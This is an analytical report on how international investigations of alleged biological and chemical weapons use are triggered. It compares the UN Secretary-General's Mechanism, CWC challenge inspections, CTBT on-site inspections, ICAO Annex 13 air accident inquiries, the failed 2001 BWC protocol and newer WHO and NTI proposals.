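In 2004 the BWC Secretariat noted that no Secretary-General had used the mechanism's procedure for a biological or toxin weapon, and there has been no such case since. The closest the UN has come is the yellow rain inquiry, which concerned a US allegation that toxins had been used. Toxins are poisons that living organisms produce, and the BWC bans them along with bacteria and viruses.

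Part of the explanation is that biological attacks have been very rare. But the mechanism also excludes many events that might look suspicious. An investigation can begin only after a member state reports a possible use of a weapon, and neither a laboratory accident nor the secret production or storage of a weapon counts as use. These limits exclude much of what the best-known biological disputes have been about.

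| Event | Main suspicion | Would it fit the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant | No, because an escape is an accident |
| Cuba, 1996 | An American aircraft spread a crop pest | Probably, because Cuba alleged a deliberate release |
| Wuhan, 2019 | A laboratory accident | No, unless a state alleged a deliberate release |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Laboratories were developing weapons | No, because the charge mainly concerned development and possession |

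The Secretary-General's mechanism did not exist in 1979, but today's version would not have covered Sverdlovsk either. Cuba had the strongest grounds for using the mechanism but instead requested a consultative meeting under the BWC. It made that request eight months after the flight, by which time a Secretary-General could have refused to investigate because too much time had passed.

Only a government can make the report, not WHO, a hospital or a laboratory. If a doctor in Southland notices that the first plague patients all attended the same concert, she has to convince a government to act. The guidelines allow any government to report, but most would want to see her records first, and Southland controls those records.

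A government also takes a diplomatic risk by reporting alleged use. It doesn't have to name a culprit, but it is saying that somebody may have broken one of the oldest bans in the law of war. If the outbreak turns out to be natural, the government will have wrongly accused somebody and harmed its own trade and tourism, or a neighbour's. A state with good laboratories and police may prefer to investigate at home, where it can control what becomes public.

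A biological attack may look like an ordinary outbreak for weeks, whereas a nerve agent causes casualties within minutes and alerts a government at once. The unusual features that would justify a report may emerge only after health workers have treated the patients and disinfected the site. A government that waits until it can make a credible allegation therefore gives the Secretary-General a reason to conclude that an investigation can no longer be objective.

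To use the Secretary-General's mechanism, a government must allege that a biological weapon was used, and must do so early, when the evidence is weakest. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism, a body in the Secretary-General's office, for outbreaks of unknown origin where no government is ready to make that allegation.

### Russia's attempts to revise the rules

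Russia has tried since 2020 to change how the mechanism works. It submitted its first draft resolution to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, with China, Nicaragua and Venezuela among the co-sponsors. According to Acheson's *Hostile amendments to disarmament* (2020), under that draft the Security Council would have asked the Secretary-General to investigate, told states the results and considered any further action. Jakob and colleagues add that the draft would have confined allegations of biological weapons use to the BWC framework, where any investigation needs a Council decision.

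*Statement by First Deputy Permanent Representative Dmitry Polyanskiy in the First Committee* presented the draft as a way to "reconfirm the fundamental character" of the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Russia also argued that the guidelines were out of date. The main text does still date from 1989, but the experts wrote it in general terms, and the 2007 revision had already updated the technical appendices.

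The committee rejected the draft on 4 November 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disputes Continue at UN First Committee*. Acheson gives 31 votes in favour, 63 against and 67 abstentions, while Jakob and colleagues give 67 against and 63 abstentions. Acheson's figures are closer to the voting pattern of the next two years.

Western governments opposed the draft because it would have extended the veto to these investigations. Iran voted for the draft as a whole but against the paragraph on the Council's role, because it thought Western countries dominated the Council and wanted the mechanism to stay independent of it. The experience of the 1980s supports both objections. The Soviet Union and the United States each had reasons to stop Pérez de Cuéllar's investigations of attacks on Iran. If he had needed the Council's approval, either country could have vetoed the missions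 that confirmed the attacks.

Russia dropped the Council's role from its drafts of 2021 and 2022, which asked the Secretary-General only to begin a review of the guidelines and collect members' views. Both drafts also failed, by 31 votes to 64 in 2021 and 30 to 65 in 2022, with 77 abstentions each time. In 2023 and 2024 Russia promoted the idea in statements on behalf of itself and 13 other states. It separately pursued a role for the Council by proposing rules for investigations under Article VI of the BWC.

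Some opponents of the later drafts replied that only the Secretary-General may start a revision of the guidelines. Paragraph 103 supports them only in part. Under it, he is to review the guidelines periodically, but he is also to bear in mind changes that members propose and to submit revisions to the Assembly "upon its request". The Assembly could therefore reasonably ask for a review.

The opponents' better argument is that the guidelines work and a review could do more harm than good. Russia had just tried to put the mechanism under the Council, and it could have proposed this again during a review. Even if the text never changed, a government facing an investigation could have cited the open review as proof that the rules were obsolete. But without a review, the guidelines keep their defects, such as the conflict between the time limits for clarification and decision.

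### Readiness in 2026

The Secretary-General's Mechanism has no inspectors of its own, so the Secretary-General would have to assemble an investigation team from a list. Governments nominate qualified experts, who may join a mission, as well as expert consultants and laboratories. The list has grown since December 2023, when UNODA presented figures on it to BWC members in *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2023). The latest figures are in UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026).

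| | December 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified experts | 626 | 649 |
| Expert consultants | 83 | 139 |
| Laboratories | 93 | 102 |

In November 2024, 47 of the 92 laboratories on the list were in the UN's Western European and Others Group, and only one was in Latin America or the Caribbean. A host state that distrusts Western governments could use this imbalance to challenge the team or its findings.

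Few of the experts have trained for a mission together. UNODA wants every qualified expert to take a basic course, but the July 2026 course in Johannesburg, the seventh since 2022, had 16 participants. If all seven were that size, they trained about 112 people, or roughly one in six of those now on the list. A fieldwork safety course in Thailand in May trained 11 experts. Germany ran a full-scale exercise in Berlin in 2022, and UNODA scheduled a pilot simulation in Brindisi, Italy, for 30 November to 4 December 2026.

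The mechanism's funding is another weakness. The UN's regular budget pays for one part-time UNODA post for the mechanism, and donor governments pay for three more staff, according to the Stimson Center's *Report of a Workshop on Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations* (2026). Voluntary contributions also fund the preparatory work, including $847,500 from Britain in March 2026. Relying on such funding makes long-term planning difficult, and if a few donors lost interest, the mechanism could have almost nobody left to manage its roster.

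The Stimson Center, an American research institute, brought together negotiators, planners and former investigators in December 2025 to discuss missions in hostile or chaotic conditions. The participants recommended planning every investigation on the assumption that it will face such conditions. A team might assemble and never deploy, or reach the country and find its movements restricted. They also stressed that interviews with patients and witnesses can matter as much as samples, because responders may have destroyed or altered the physical evidence. Many scientists have little experience of questioning frightened people, so a team of good microbiologists could still miss important testimony.

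A host government's promise of access rarely guaranteed cooperation from its local officials. Participants saw checkpoints appear without warning and security escorts withdraw. On some missions, customs officers delayed or confiscated essential equipment, which under the 1989 guidelines should cross the border without inspection.

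## Automatic and near-automatic triggers in other treaties

Unlike the Secretary-General's guidelines, a treaty can oblige states to admit investigators. It can also allow an inquiry to start with little or no political decision. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, one member can demand an inspection of another. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, would require a council vote on each request. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, obliges a state to investigate serious air accidents on its territory. The draft BWC protocol, which failed in 2001, drew on the two weapons treaties.

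| | Challenge inspection (chemical weapons) | On-site inspection (nuclear tests) | Air accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | Any member | Any member | Nobody needs to ask |
| About what? | A possible breach at any site in another member state | A possible nuclear explosion | An accident with deaths, serious injuries or serious damage, or a missing aircraft |
| On how much evidence? | "All appropriate information" behind the concern | Monitoring data or other technical information | The accident itself |
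| Who decides? | The requesting member, unless 31 of 41 council members stop it | At least 30 of 51 council members | Nobody |
| Can the host state refuse? | Not lawfully, but it can shield secrets | Not lawfully, once the council approves | It runs the investigation itself |
| What if nobody acts by the deadline? | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection | Another state involved may investigate from outside |

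### Challenge inspection

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit by international inspectors to a site that another government has chosen. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives every member the right to request one at "any facility or location" under another member's control, whether or not that member has declared the site. The requesting state writes to the Director-General and the 41-state Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors.

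The request must name the state, the site, the point of entry and the treaty provisions at issue, and explain what raised the concern. The Director-General checks that it is complete and, if it isn't, helps the requesting state correct it, but does not judge whether the suspicion is convincing. Preparations begin once the request is complete.

The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention and three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote to stop it. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision. If the Council does not meet or does not reach 31 votes, the inspection goes ahead as planned. The threshold for this red-light vote is so high that the trigger is close to automatic.

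After every challenge inspection, the Council reviews whether the request was justified. If the requesting state abused the procedure, the Council considers charging it some of the cost. The Council therefore screens requests mostly after the visit, when the inspectors' findings are available.

### How the host can protect its secrets

Every member has agreed in advance to admit these inspections. The timetable is in Part X of the convention's verification annex, available from the Federation of American Scientists as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

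| Hours after the team reaches the point of entry | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General has sent the host the request and the location of the site |
| 12 | The host has begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed a wider one |
| 36 | The host has taken the team to the perimeter |
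| 108 | The host has let the team inside |

At the perimeter, the team can immediately take air, soil and effluent samples and watch the exits. Inside, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see, which is called managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, chosen by the inspectors. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for the chemicals listed in the convention or their breakdown products. If the host withholds something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the item is unrelated to the suspected breach.

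A host can thus have five days between learning of the request and giving inspectors access to the site. The exit checks are meant to stop it from removing evidence in that time, but inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site. This limit matters less for a chemical plant, with its tanks and contaminated pipes, than it would for a biological laboratory, where someone could carry out a vial containing the key evidence in a pocket.

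If a host country still refuses to let inspectors in, the other treaty members can suspend some of its rights or take the matter to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action.

### Why nobody has requested one

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) states that no member had requested a challenge inspection or the treaty's related investigation of alleged use since the convention took effect in 1997. No request has become public since the update was published.

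States have suspected violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention without requesting a challenge inspection. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. Two years after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, Greengarden (2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

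One explanation is that members have found less confrontational ways to send inspectors. The OPCW update lists operations in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain, all arranged case by case. It also notes that the drafters were writing for a different political and security environment. Many of these missions helped a government that wanted help, as Britain did after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, so they don't replace a procedure for inspecting a country whose government wants to keep inspectors out.

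The risks to the accusing state explain more of why the procedure has not been used. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence sources to identify the right building. If the inspectors find nothing, because the intelligence was wrong or the accused state removed the evidence, the accused can present the result as an acquittal. It can also retaliate with a request of its own. The longer the procedure goes unused, the more hostile the first request will seem.

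The dispute over Syria's Shayrat air base shows how both sides can avoid requesting a challenge inspection. The United States said that the aircraft behind the April 2017 sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun had flown from Shayrat, but it showed little interest in having outsiders inspect the base, according to The Century Foundation, an American research institute. Syria's allies Russia and Iran called for inspectors to go there. Either could have requested a challenge inspection, which would have gone ahead unless at least 31 members of the Executive Council voted to stop it. Instead they proposed a new arrangement that added Russian and other experts to the teams, and the Council voted it down. A challenge inspection would not have given Russia that influence, because the Director-General picks the team and must leave out nationals of the requesting state.

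### Sudan as a current test

In April 2025 the United States concluded that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in the country's civil war. Sudan denied this and set up a national committee, which said in an interim report that it had found no evidence at the sites it had examined. At the OPCW in July 2026, the American ambassador replied that domestic inquiries were "not a substitute" for independent verification and called for unhindered access (Flatoff 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*).

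The United States could have demanded that access itself, without winning a vote. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* had urged members to support an investigation, including by challenge inspection, and asked the US government to publish the evidence behind its sanctions. In September 2026, after the *Washington Post* reported on what appeared to be a secret Sudanese programme to make chlorine bombs, former OPCW officials also called for an inquiry. According to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026), one of them thought the material was consistent with a weapons programme but insufficient to show use.

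Governments have so far chosen the convention's milder procedure, a request for clarification. In a 2025 *Note Verbale*, Mauritania's Permanent Mission to the OPCW asked the Executive Council to consider other states' reports on Sudan to "help clarify the situation". The OPCW told The National that several countries had formally sought clarification from Sudan. A state that receives such a request must reply within 10 days. If the reply is inadequate, the Council can have experts examine the available information, but the procedure gives the experts no right to visit a site.

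The OPCW's own staff "cannot initiate any investigation" under the convention, as the Director-General reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). In November 2026 a new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that nobody had yet given her staff detailed information on Sudan, and she invited governments to provide it, confidentially if they preferred. *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that Britain was still asking Sudan to complete its national investigation.

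Nineteen months after the American finding, the most powerful inspection right in any of these treaties had not brought any inspectors to Sudan, and the voting rule was not the obstacle. The reluctance to share information is consistent with accusers wanting to protect their sources or doubting that their evidence would hold up, though governments may also have judged that a team could not work safely in a war.

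Even a government willing to make a request might not get a team in on time. It has to name a point of entry, but according to the OPCW update, 51 members had not done so by 31 May 2025. Another 20 had not provided usable information on visas for inspectors.

### On-site inspection under the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. If the treaty were in force, any member could request an inspection to find out whether an explosion had taken place, and the inspectors would have a right of physical access (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026). Nobody can request an inspection yet because 44 named states must all ratify the treaty before it enters into force. Nine of them, including China, Russia and the United States, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification.

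The treaty is more specific than the Chemical Weapons Convention about evidence. Article IV requires a request to be based on data from the International Monitoring System, on technical information that a state has lawfully gathered by its own means, such as satellites, or on both. The monitoring system is a worldwide network of sensors that detect shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gases. It already operates, and it detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

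A request could not rest on a defector's account alone. This makes it harder to bring an invented allegation, because other members can check the same sensor readings. But the rule suits events that sensors can detect from around the world. If a similar rule had applied to the anthrax escape at Sverdlovsk, the United States could not have relied on émigrés' accounts of the deaths.

After receiving a request, the organisation's Director-General would ask the suspected state to provide an explanation within 72 hours. The 51-member Executive Council would have to decide within 96 hours of the request, and the inspection would start only if at least 30 members voted for it.

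The threshold was a compromise. Several Western governments wanted inspections to go ahead unless there was a vote to stop them, as with chemical weapons, while China wanted inspections to require a two-thirds majority. The chairman's draft of June 1996 required a simple majority, or 26 votes. China and the United States then agreed on 30.

Once inspectors are at work, they must send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members votes to end it. A suspected state that has lost the first vote would need 26 governments to side with it openly to stop the inspection. The negotiators were evidently more worried about starting an unjustified inspection than about letting one continue, which makes sense if the early findings help show whether the suspicion was reasonable.

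### The same council under different rules

Suppose Northland requests an inspection of a chemical plant in Southland, and neither country sits on the 41-member council. Ten members support the inspection, 12 oppose it and 19 abstain.

The green-light vote is assumed to require the Chemical Weapons Convention's usual majority for decisions of substance, which is two-thirds of all council members, or 28. The red-light vote in the second row follows the convention's actual rule for challenge inspections. The last row changes only the majority.

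| Rule | Votes needed | Votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-light, two-thirds of all members | 28 to start it | 10 | No inspection |
| Red-light, three-quarters of all members | 31 to stop it | 12 | Inspection goes ahead |
| Red-light, simple majority of those voting | 12 of 22 to stop it | 12 | No inspection |

Northland gets its inspection under the convention's rule, even though it has fewer supporters than opponents. To block the inspection, Southland would need all 19 abstaining members to join the 12 opponents, which would give it exactly the 31 votes required. Under the green-light rule, Northland would need 18 of those 19 members to vote for the inspection.

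The last row shows that asking the council whether to stop an inspection does not by itself protect the request. If only the votes cast count, 12 opponents can block the inspection while 19 governments abstain. Article IX instead counts the votes to stop an inspection as a share "of all its members", so abstentions make it harder to block.

### Air accidents: the event starts the inquiry

An air accident investigation can start without an accusation. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the state where an accident happens "shall institute an investigation", or may delegate the work to another state or a regional body. Annex 13 defines an accident by observable facts, such as a death, a serious injury, structural damage or a missing aircraft, so a government need not decide whether a crash was an attack before it opens the inquiry.

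Annex 13 investigations aim to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that maintains the annex, has no investigators with a right to intervene. Its officials join only when the investigating state asks them to, according to ICAO's *Fact Sheet Accident Investigation*.

Other states have defined rights to take part. The states where the aircraft is registered, where its operator is based, and where it was designed and built may each appoint an accredited representative, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, a summary by the international pilots' federation, IFALPA. The representative joins the investigation and may bring advisers. Representatives can also comment on the draft final report and ask for their comments to be appended, according to the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigators. But representatives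 may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without the investigating state's consent.

A state whose citizens died has weaker rights. It may send an expert to visit the scene. The expert receives the final report, but otherwise gets only progress updates and the factual information that the investigating state has approved for release.

Recent editions of the annex also recommend that if a state does nothing, another state involved, starting with the state of registry, ask it to delegate the investigation. If there is no reply within 30 days, the state that asked should investigate with whatever information is available. It still needs the other state's permission to enter its territory.

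### Flight PS752: when the investigator is the suspect

On 8 January 2020, Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The crash happened in Iran, so Annex 13 made Iran responsible for investigating it.

Iran at first blamed a technical fault. On 9 January, Canada's prime minister said that intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile, and videos of a missile strike were circulating. On 11 January, Iran admitted that its forces had fired by mistake. The pressure to admit this came from foreign intelligence and videos filmed by the public, as it was too early for the formal investigation to have produced the admission.

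The investigation still went ahead. Ukraine took part as the state of the airline and of the aircraft's registration, and the United States was entitled to take part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft. But Iran held the flight recorders, and French specialists did not read them until July, more than six months after the crash, in Paris with foreign representatives present. Recorders keep their data, so the delay led to far less loss of evidence than it would have after a disease outbreak.

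Iran said in its final report, in March 2021, that an air defence operator had mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. Ukraine and Canada rejected the report as inadequate. Canada's accident investigators complained that it explained what had happened but not why, in particular why Iran had left its airspace open to civilian flights while its forces expected an American attack. The deaths of 55 Canadian citizens did not entitle Canada to appoint an accredited representative to the investigation. Canada set up its own forensic team, which had no access to the crash site. In June 2021 the team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, and it held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the decisions that had led to it.

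Annex 13 led Iran to investigate and publish a report, although the government had strong reasons to do neither. But it could not make the investigation independent, since Iran decided which of its own commanders to question and what to publish. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine later took Iran to the International Court of Justice, but they had to use a separate treaty on attacks against civil aircraft.

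A state can avoid this conflict of interest by handing the investigation over. In July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed separatists. Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, the country with the most victims. The Dutch investigators still had to wait months to recover wreckage from territory the separatists held. Annex 13 leaves the decision to delegate with the state where the aircraft came down, so Iran could keep the investigation of PS752.

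## Proposals to widen or automate the trigger for biological events

Disease outbreaks have no equivalent of Annex 13, under which an aircraft accident automatically obliges a state to investigate. Governments have come closest to an automatic trigger with the draft BWC protocol, which failed in 2001. It would have let an investigation of an alleged biological attack go ahead unless a council of member states voted to stop it. A request to investigate a suspicious outbreak in another country would still have needed a vote in favour.

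Later proposals have covered more kinds of event, but their triggers have been less automatic. In 2020 and 2021, Australia and an independent panel proposed giving WHO investigators stronger rights of entry. NTI's Joint Assessment Mechanism would examine outbreaks of unknown origin, but only if the UN Secretary-General chose to use it. None of these proposals would have made the facts of an outbreak enough to start an inquiry.

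### Five votes in the 2001 draft

BWC members began negotiating the protocol in 1995. By early 2001 they still hadn't agreed on several questions, so their chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, wrote a compromise text and issued it on 30 March. The text would have created an organisation with about 250 staff and a 51-member Executive Council, according to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*.

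Any member could have requested an investigation by writing to the organisation's Director-General, who would have checked that the request contained the required information, such as the approximate time and place of the suspected activity. Press reports alone would not have counted as evidence.

A field investigation would have examined an area where someone might have released a biological agent, or where an outbreak had raised suspicion. A facility investigation would have examined a particular site, such as a laboratory or vaccine plant. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) sets out the voting rule, which depended on the type of investigation and on whose territory it would take place. The last column of the table assumes that 40 of the 51 council members vote.

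| Subject of the request | Location | Rule | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of a biological weapon | Requesting state | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it | 30 to stop |
| Alleged use of a biological weapon | Another state | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it | 21 to stop |
| Suspicious outbreak | Requesting state | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it | 27 to stop |
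| Suspicious outbreak | Another state | Goes ahead only if a simple majority approves | 21 to start |
| Suspect facility | Any member state | Goes ahead only if a simple majority approves | 21 to start |

Tóth's proposal was a compromise between two rival rules still in the negotiators' earlier text, one requiring a three-quarters majority to stop an investigation and the other requiring the same majority to start one. His compromise made the trigger nearly automatic when a state requested an investigation on its own territory, where access would be easiest. It was most restrictive for outbreaks in other countries and for laboratories, presumably because most outbreaks are natural and laboratories hold secrets.

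The difference between a red-light and a green-light vote was smaller in this draft than it looks. Pearson and colleagues specify majorities of members "present and voting", so abstentions would not have counted. Suppose 18 council members support an inquiry in another state, 17 oppose it and 16 abstain. The inquiry goes ahead whether the question is an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak. If one supporter changes sides, it fails in both cases. With a simple majority of votes cast, the two rules produce different results only if the vote is tied or the council doesn't vote at all.

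Brugger's summary instead describes the majorities as shares of the whole council. If so, stopping an inquiry into an alleged attack would have taken 26 votes, so 17 would not have been enough. Pearson and colleagues' wording is probably the better guide, because it is more specific and they compare the text with its predecessor article by article.

### What the host would have owed investigators

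The host state would have received at least 12 hours' notice before a team arrived. According to Brugger, it would have had to provide access to the area of a field investigation within 48 hours of the team's arrival, and to a facility within 108 hours of being notified. A field team could have had up to 30 members and stayed for up to 30 days. A facility team would have been limited to 25 members and 84 hours, unless the host agreed to more.

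The draft was much weaker on what investigators could do once they arrived. They would have negotiated access with the host, which had "the right to make the final decision". The host could cover equipment, limit time in a room, or refuse to let a facility team take any samples. A host that restricted access was expected to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance with the BWC by other means. The Executive Council could suspend the requesting state's right to request investigations or to sit on the council if it later decided that the state had abused the procedure.

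If the draft had been in force when anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States could have requested a field investigation of the outbreak, but it would have needed a majority of the votes cast in the Executive Council. It would probably have won that vote, since the General Assembly voted by a large majority in 1980 for an inquiry into the "yellow rain" allegations, although the Council would have been smaller and had different members.

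The team would have needed a second majority vote to enter the military plant, because the draft treated extending a field investigation to a facility as a new facility investigation. Even then, the Soviet Union could have kept the team out of the important rooms. But a field investigation might have been enough, since Meselson's team later traced the anthrax to the plant mainly from interviews and records in the city.

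### Why the United States rejected the draft

*A Turning Point to Nowhere* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that by July 2001 about fifty states, nearly all of those taking part, had accepted Tóth's text as a basis for finishing the negotiations. On 25 July the United States rejected both the text and the idea of a legally binding protocol of this kind. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

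Mahley argued mainly that the Chemical Weapons Convention was the wrong model for biology. Plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are fairly few and recognisable, so governments can declare them and inspectors can visit them regularly. But almost any biological facility of some size could be used for weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and said the list kept changing. Inspectors could visit only a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons.

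He also argued that visits would endanger commercial secrets and American research on defences against biological weapons. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce "useful, accurate, or complete information". Finally, he objected to demands by some governments that the protocol replace existing controls on exports of biological equipment.

Supporters of the protocol replied that it did not have to be perfect to be useful. Australia agreed that "absolute verification" was impossible but thought the protocol would make cheating harder, and pointed out that the text already contained measures to protect confidential information. Brazil said no treaty could be foolproof, and the European Union did not accept that the costs outweighed the benefits. Opinion was divided in Washington too. The State Department published Mahley's *The Biological Weapons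 Convention* (2001) for a congressional hearing on 10 July. Another witness at that hearing, Leonard, testified that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its imperfections.

Mahley's strongest argument applies mainly to declarations and routine visits. An investigation on request starts with a particular outbreak or building, so it doesn't depend on a complete list of laboratories. Mahley wanted more freedom to investigate outbreaks. He said their effects were among the less ambiguous signs of a weapons programme, and he criticised other governments for trying to restrict such investigations. The American rejection is therefore poor evidence that governments would refuse any automatic trigger for outbreaks. But Mahley's concern about secrets would apply to any inquiry that led into a laboratory.

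The protocol might not have succeeded even with American support. Rissanen reports that some diplomats suspected others of endorsing the text to gain easy political credit, because they expected the United States to reject it. Australia noted that other delegations still had significant differences or had never shown much urgency. The remaining governments decided not to finish the protocol without the United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry. Some diplomats expected China and Russia to stay out too.

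According to an account quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), a protocol was "never a priority objective" for senior leaders in the US executive branch. The United States later said it would oppose new calls for negotiations that failed to deal with the problems of 2001, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The old negotiations could formally resume. The BWC Working Group's 2025 draft report records that the group's creation did not supersede or change the 1994 negotiating mandate.

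### Stronger inspection powers for WHO

The COVID-19 pandemic revived the idea of compulsory access, this time for health investigators. In April 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested that WHO needed powers like those of weapons inspectors, so that a team could enter a country without an invitation. He argued that membership of WHO should bring obligations. His proposal dealt more with entry than with what would trigger an investigation. He did not specify how much evidence WHO would need or whether its member states would vote on each mission.

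France and Britain responded that governments should deal with the pandemic first. The following month Australia supported the World Health Assembly's milder resolution, which led to the mission to Wuhan but gave WHO no new right of entry.

That resolution also led WHO to set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf. In May 2021 the Panel recommended that WHO have the power to investigate pathogens with pandemic potential in any country, with short-notice access to the relevant sites. Countries would provide samples and give international experts standing multiple-entry visas, so that a government could not delay a team by holding up its visas. The Panel also wanted WHO to be able to publish information about such outbreaks without a government's prior approval.

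Under this recommendation, WHO could have started an investigation by its own decision, without a request or a vote. The recommendation left open what would happen if a country still refused to let the team in.

In the negotiations that followed, governments weakened the Panel's proposal on access and then dropped it. The American proposal of January 2022 to amend the International Health Regulations would have required a host country to make reasonable efforts to give WHO teams short-term access to relevant sites, and to explain any refusal. The amendments adopted in 2024 contain neither requirement. An early draft of the Pandemic Agreement, from February 2023, would have had countries help WHO reach outbreak areas rapidly, but the final text does not oblige them to admit anyone.

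The Panel had a little more success with its proposal on information. Governments changed "may" to "should" in the rule on WHO sharing information with other states when a host declines WHO's help.

### The Joint Assessment Mechanism

The Joint Assessment Mechanism would be based in the office of the UN Secretary-General, outside WHO. NTI first proposed it in 2020, after running a simulated crisis with the Munich Security Conference that February. To decide how to respond, participants needed to know whether a fictional outbreak had come from poor laboratory safety or an attack. The fullest description is in NTI's white paper *The Joint Assessment Mechanism* (2021), whose current version covers events up to November 2023.

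NTI wants to fill the gap between WHO's work on natural outbreaks and the Secretary-General's authority over alleged attacks, so that events of unknown origin are covered. COVID-19 fell into that gap because the main suspected alternative to a natural origin was a laboratory accident rather than an attack.

WHO's standing advisory group on the origins of new pathogens has no field teams, so it cannot investigate an event on site. In 2025 it still lacked data from China, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early COVID-19 patients, according to MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19*. In June of that year, Tedros said that all hypotheses "must remain on the table", according to Global News' *WHO still seeking COVID-19 origin, says all scenarios ‘remain on the table’* (2025).

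The new mechanism would have a small permanent staff, including a liaison officer from WHO, and a list of experts it could send into the field. Between crises, the staff would combine health data, such as the genomes of circulating pathogens and the pattern of cases, with information that epidemiologists don't usually collect. NTI's examples include satellite images, financial transactions, social media and scientific publications. The staff could use these to learn where laboratories handle especially dangerous pathogens or where terrorist groups are active. They would then know what was normal in a region before anything unusual happened.

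This is the most original part of the proposal, because the existing UN mechanism has experts on call but no unit that watches for suspicious outbreaks. It may also be the hardest part for governments to accept. In 2000 a UN panel on peace operations proposed a central unit to analyse information about conflicts, and member states blocked it, partly because they feared it would become an intelligence service. A unit that studied bank transfers and satellite images of laboratories would raise the same fear.

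### How an assessment would start

WHO would normally investigate first. If the origin remained unclear, the Secretary-General could task the mechanism with an assessment. NTI gives two examples of what might prompt him to do so. WHO might send him an inquiry about an international health emergency because it was unsure of the origin or suspected that it was not natural. He might also act on his own view that an event's origin was uncertain or not natural.

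In Southland, for example, WHO's epidemiologists might find plague cases in two distant towns with almost identical bacterial genomes. WHO could ask the Secretary-General for an assessment without accusing anyone, and Northland would not have to make an allegation. But the Secretary-General could decline. NTI's design sets no standard of evidence that would oblige him to act and no deadline for his decision, and it gives Northland no right to insist on an assessment.

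The trigger would therefore cover more events than the Secretary-General's existing authority, but it would be even more discretionary. Under the 1989 guidelines, he should decide within 24 hours if possible and give reasons if he does not send a team. NTI argues that procedures must be flexible because every outbreak brings surprises. That is a good reason to let scientists choose their methods, but a weaker reason to set no deadline for deciding whether to investigate, since evidence decays in every outbreak.

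Once it had an assignment, the mechanism would decide what further evidence it needed. It could start with remote data and, if a field mission was necessary, draw on experts and equipment from WHO or the Secretary-General's Mechanism. NTI wants it to be able to visit sites "on short notice" but acknowledges that organising a safe mission would probably take weeks. In many outbreaks WHO staff would already be on site, and the mechanism might help most by telling them what else to look for.

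### What would follow from an assessment

| Likely origin | Next step | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Responsibility returns to WHO | WHO |
| Deliberate | An investigation under the Secretary-General's Mechanism | A UN member state, by formally alleging the use of a weapon |
| Accidental | Not specified in advance | The Secretary-General, case by case |

If a UN assessment found that an attack was likely, a state would still have to make a formal allegation to start an investigation of alleged use. NTI accepts that if no state did, the outcome would be the same as it is today. But a government could cite the UN's assessment, so it would rely less on secret evidence and run less risk of looking malicious. That might persuade a cautious government to make the allegation, but it would do little to persuade one that feared losing trade with the accused state.

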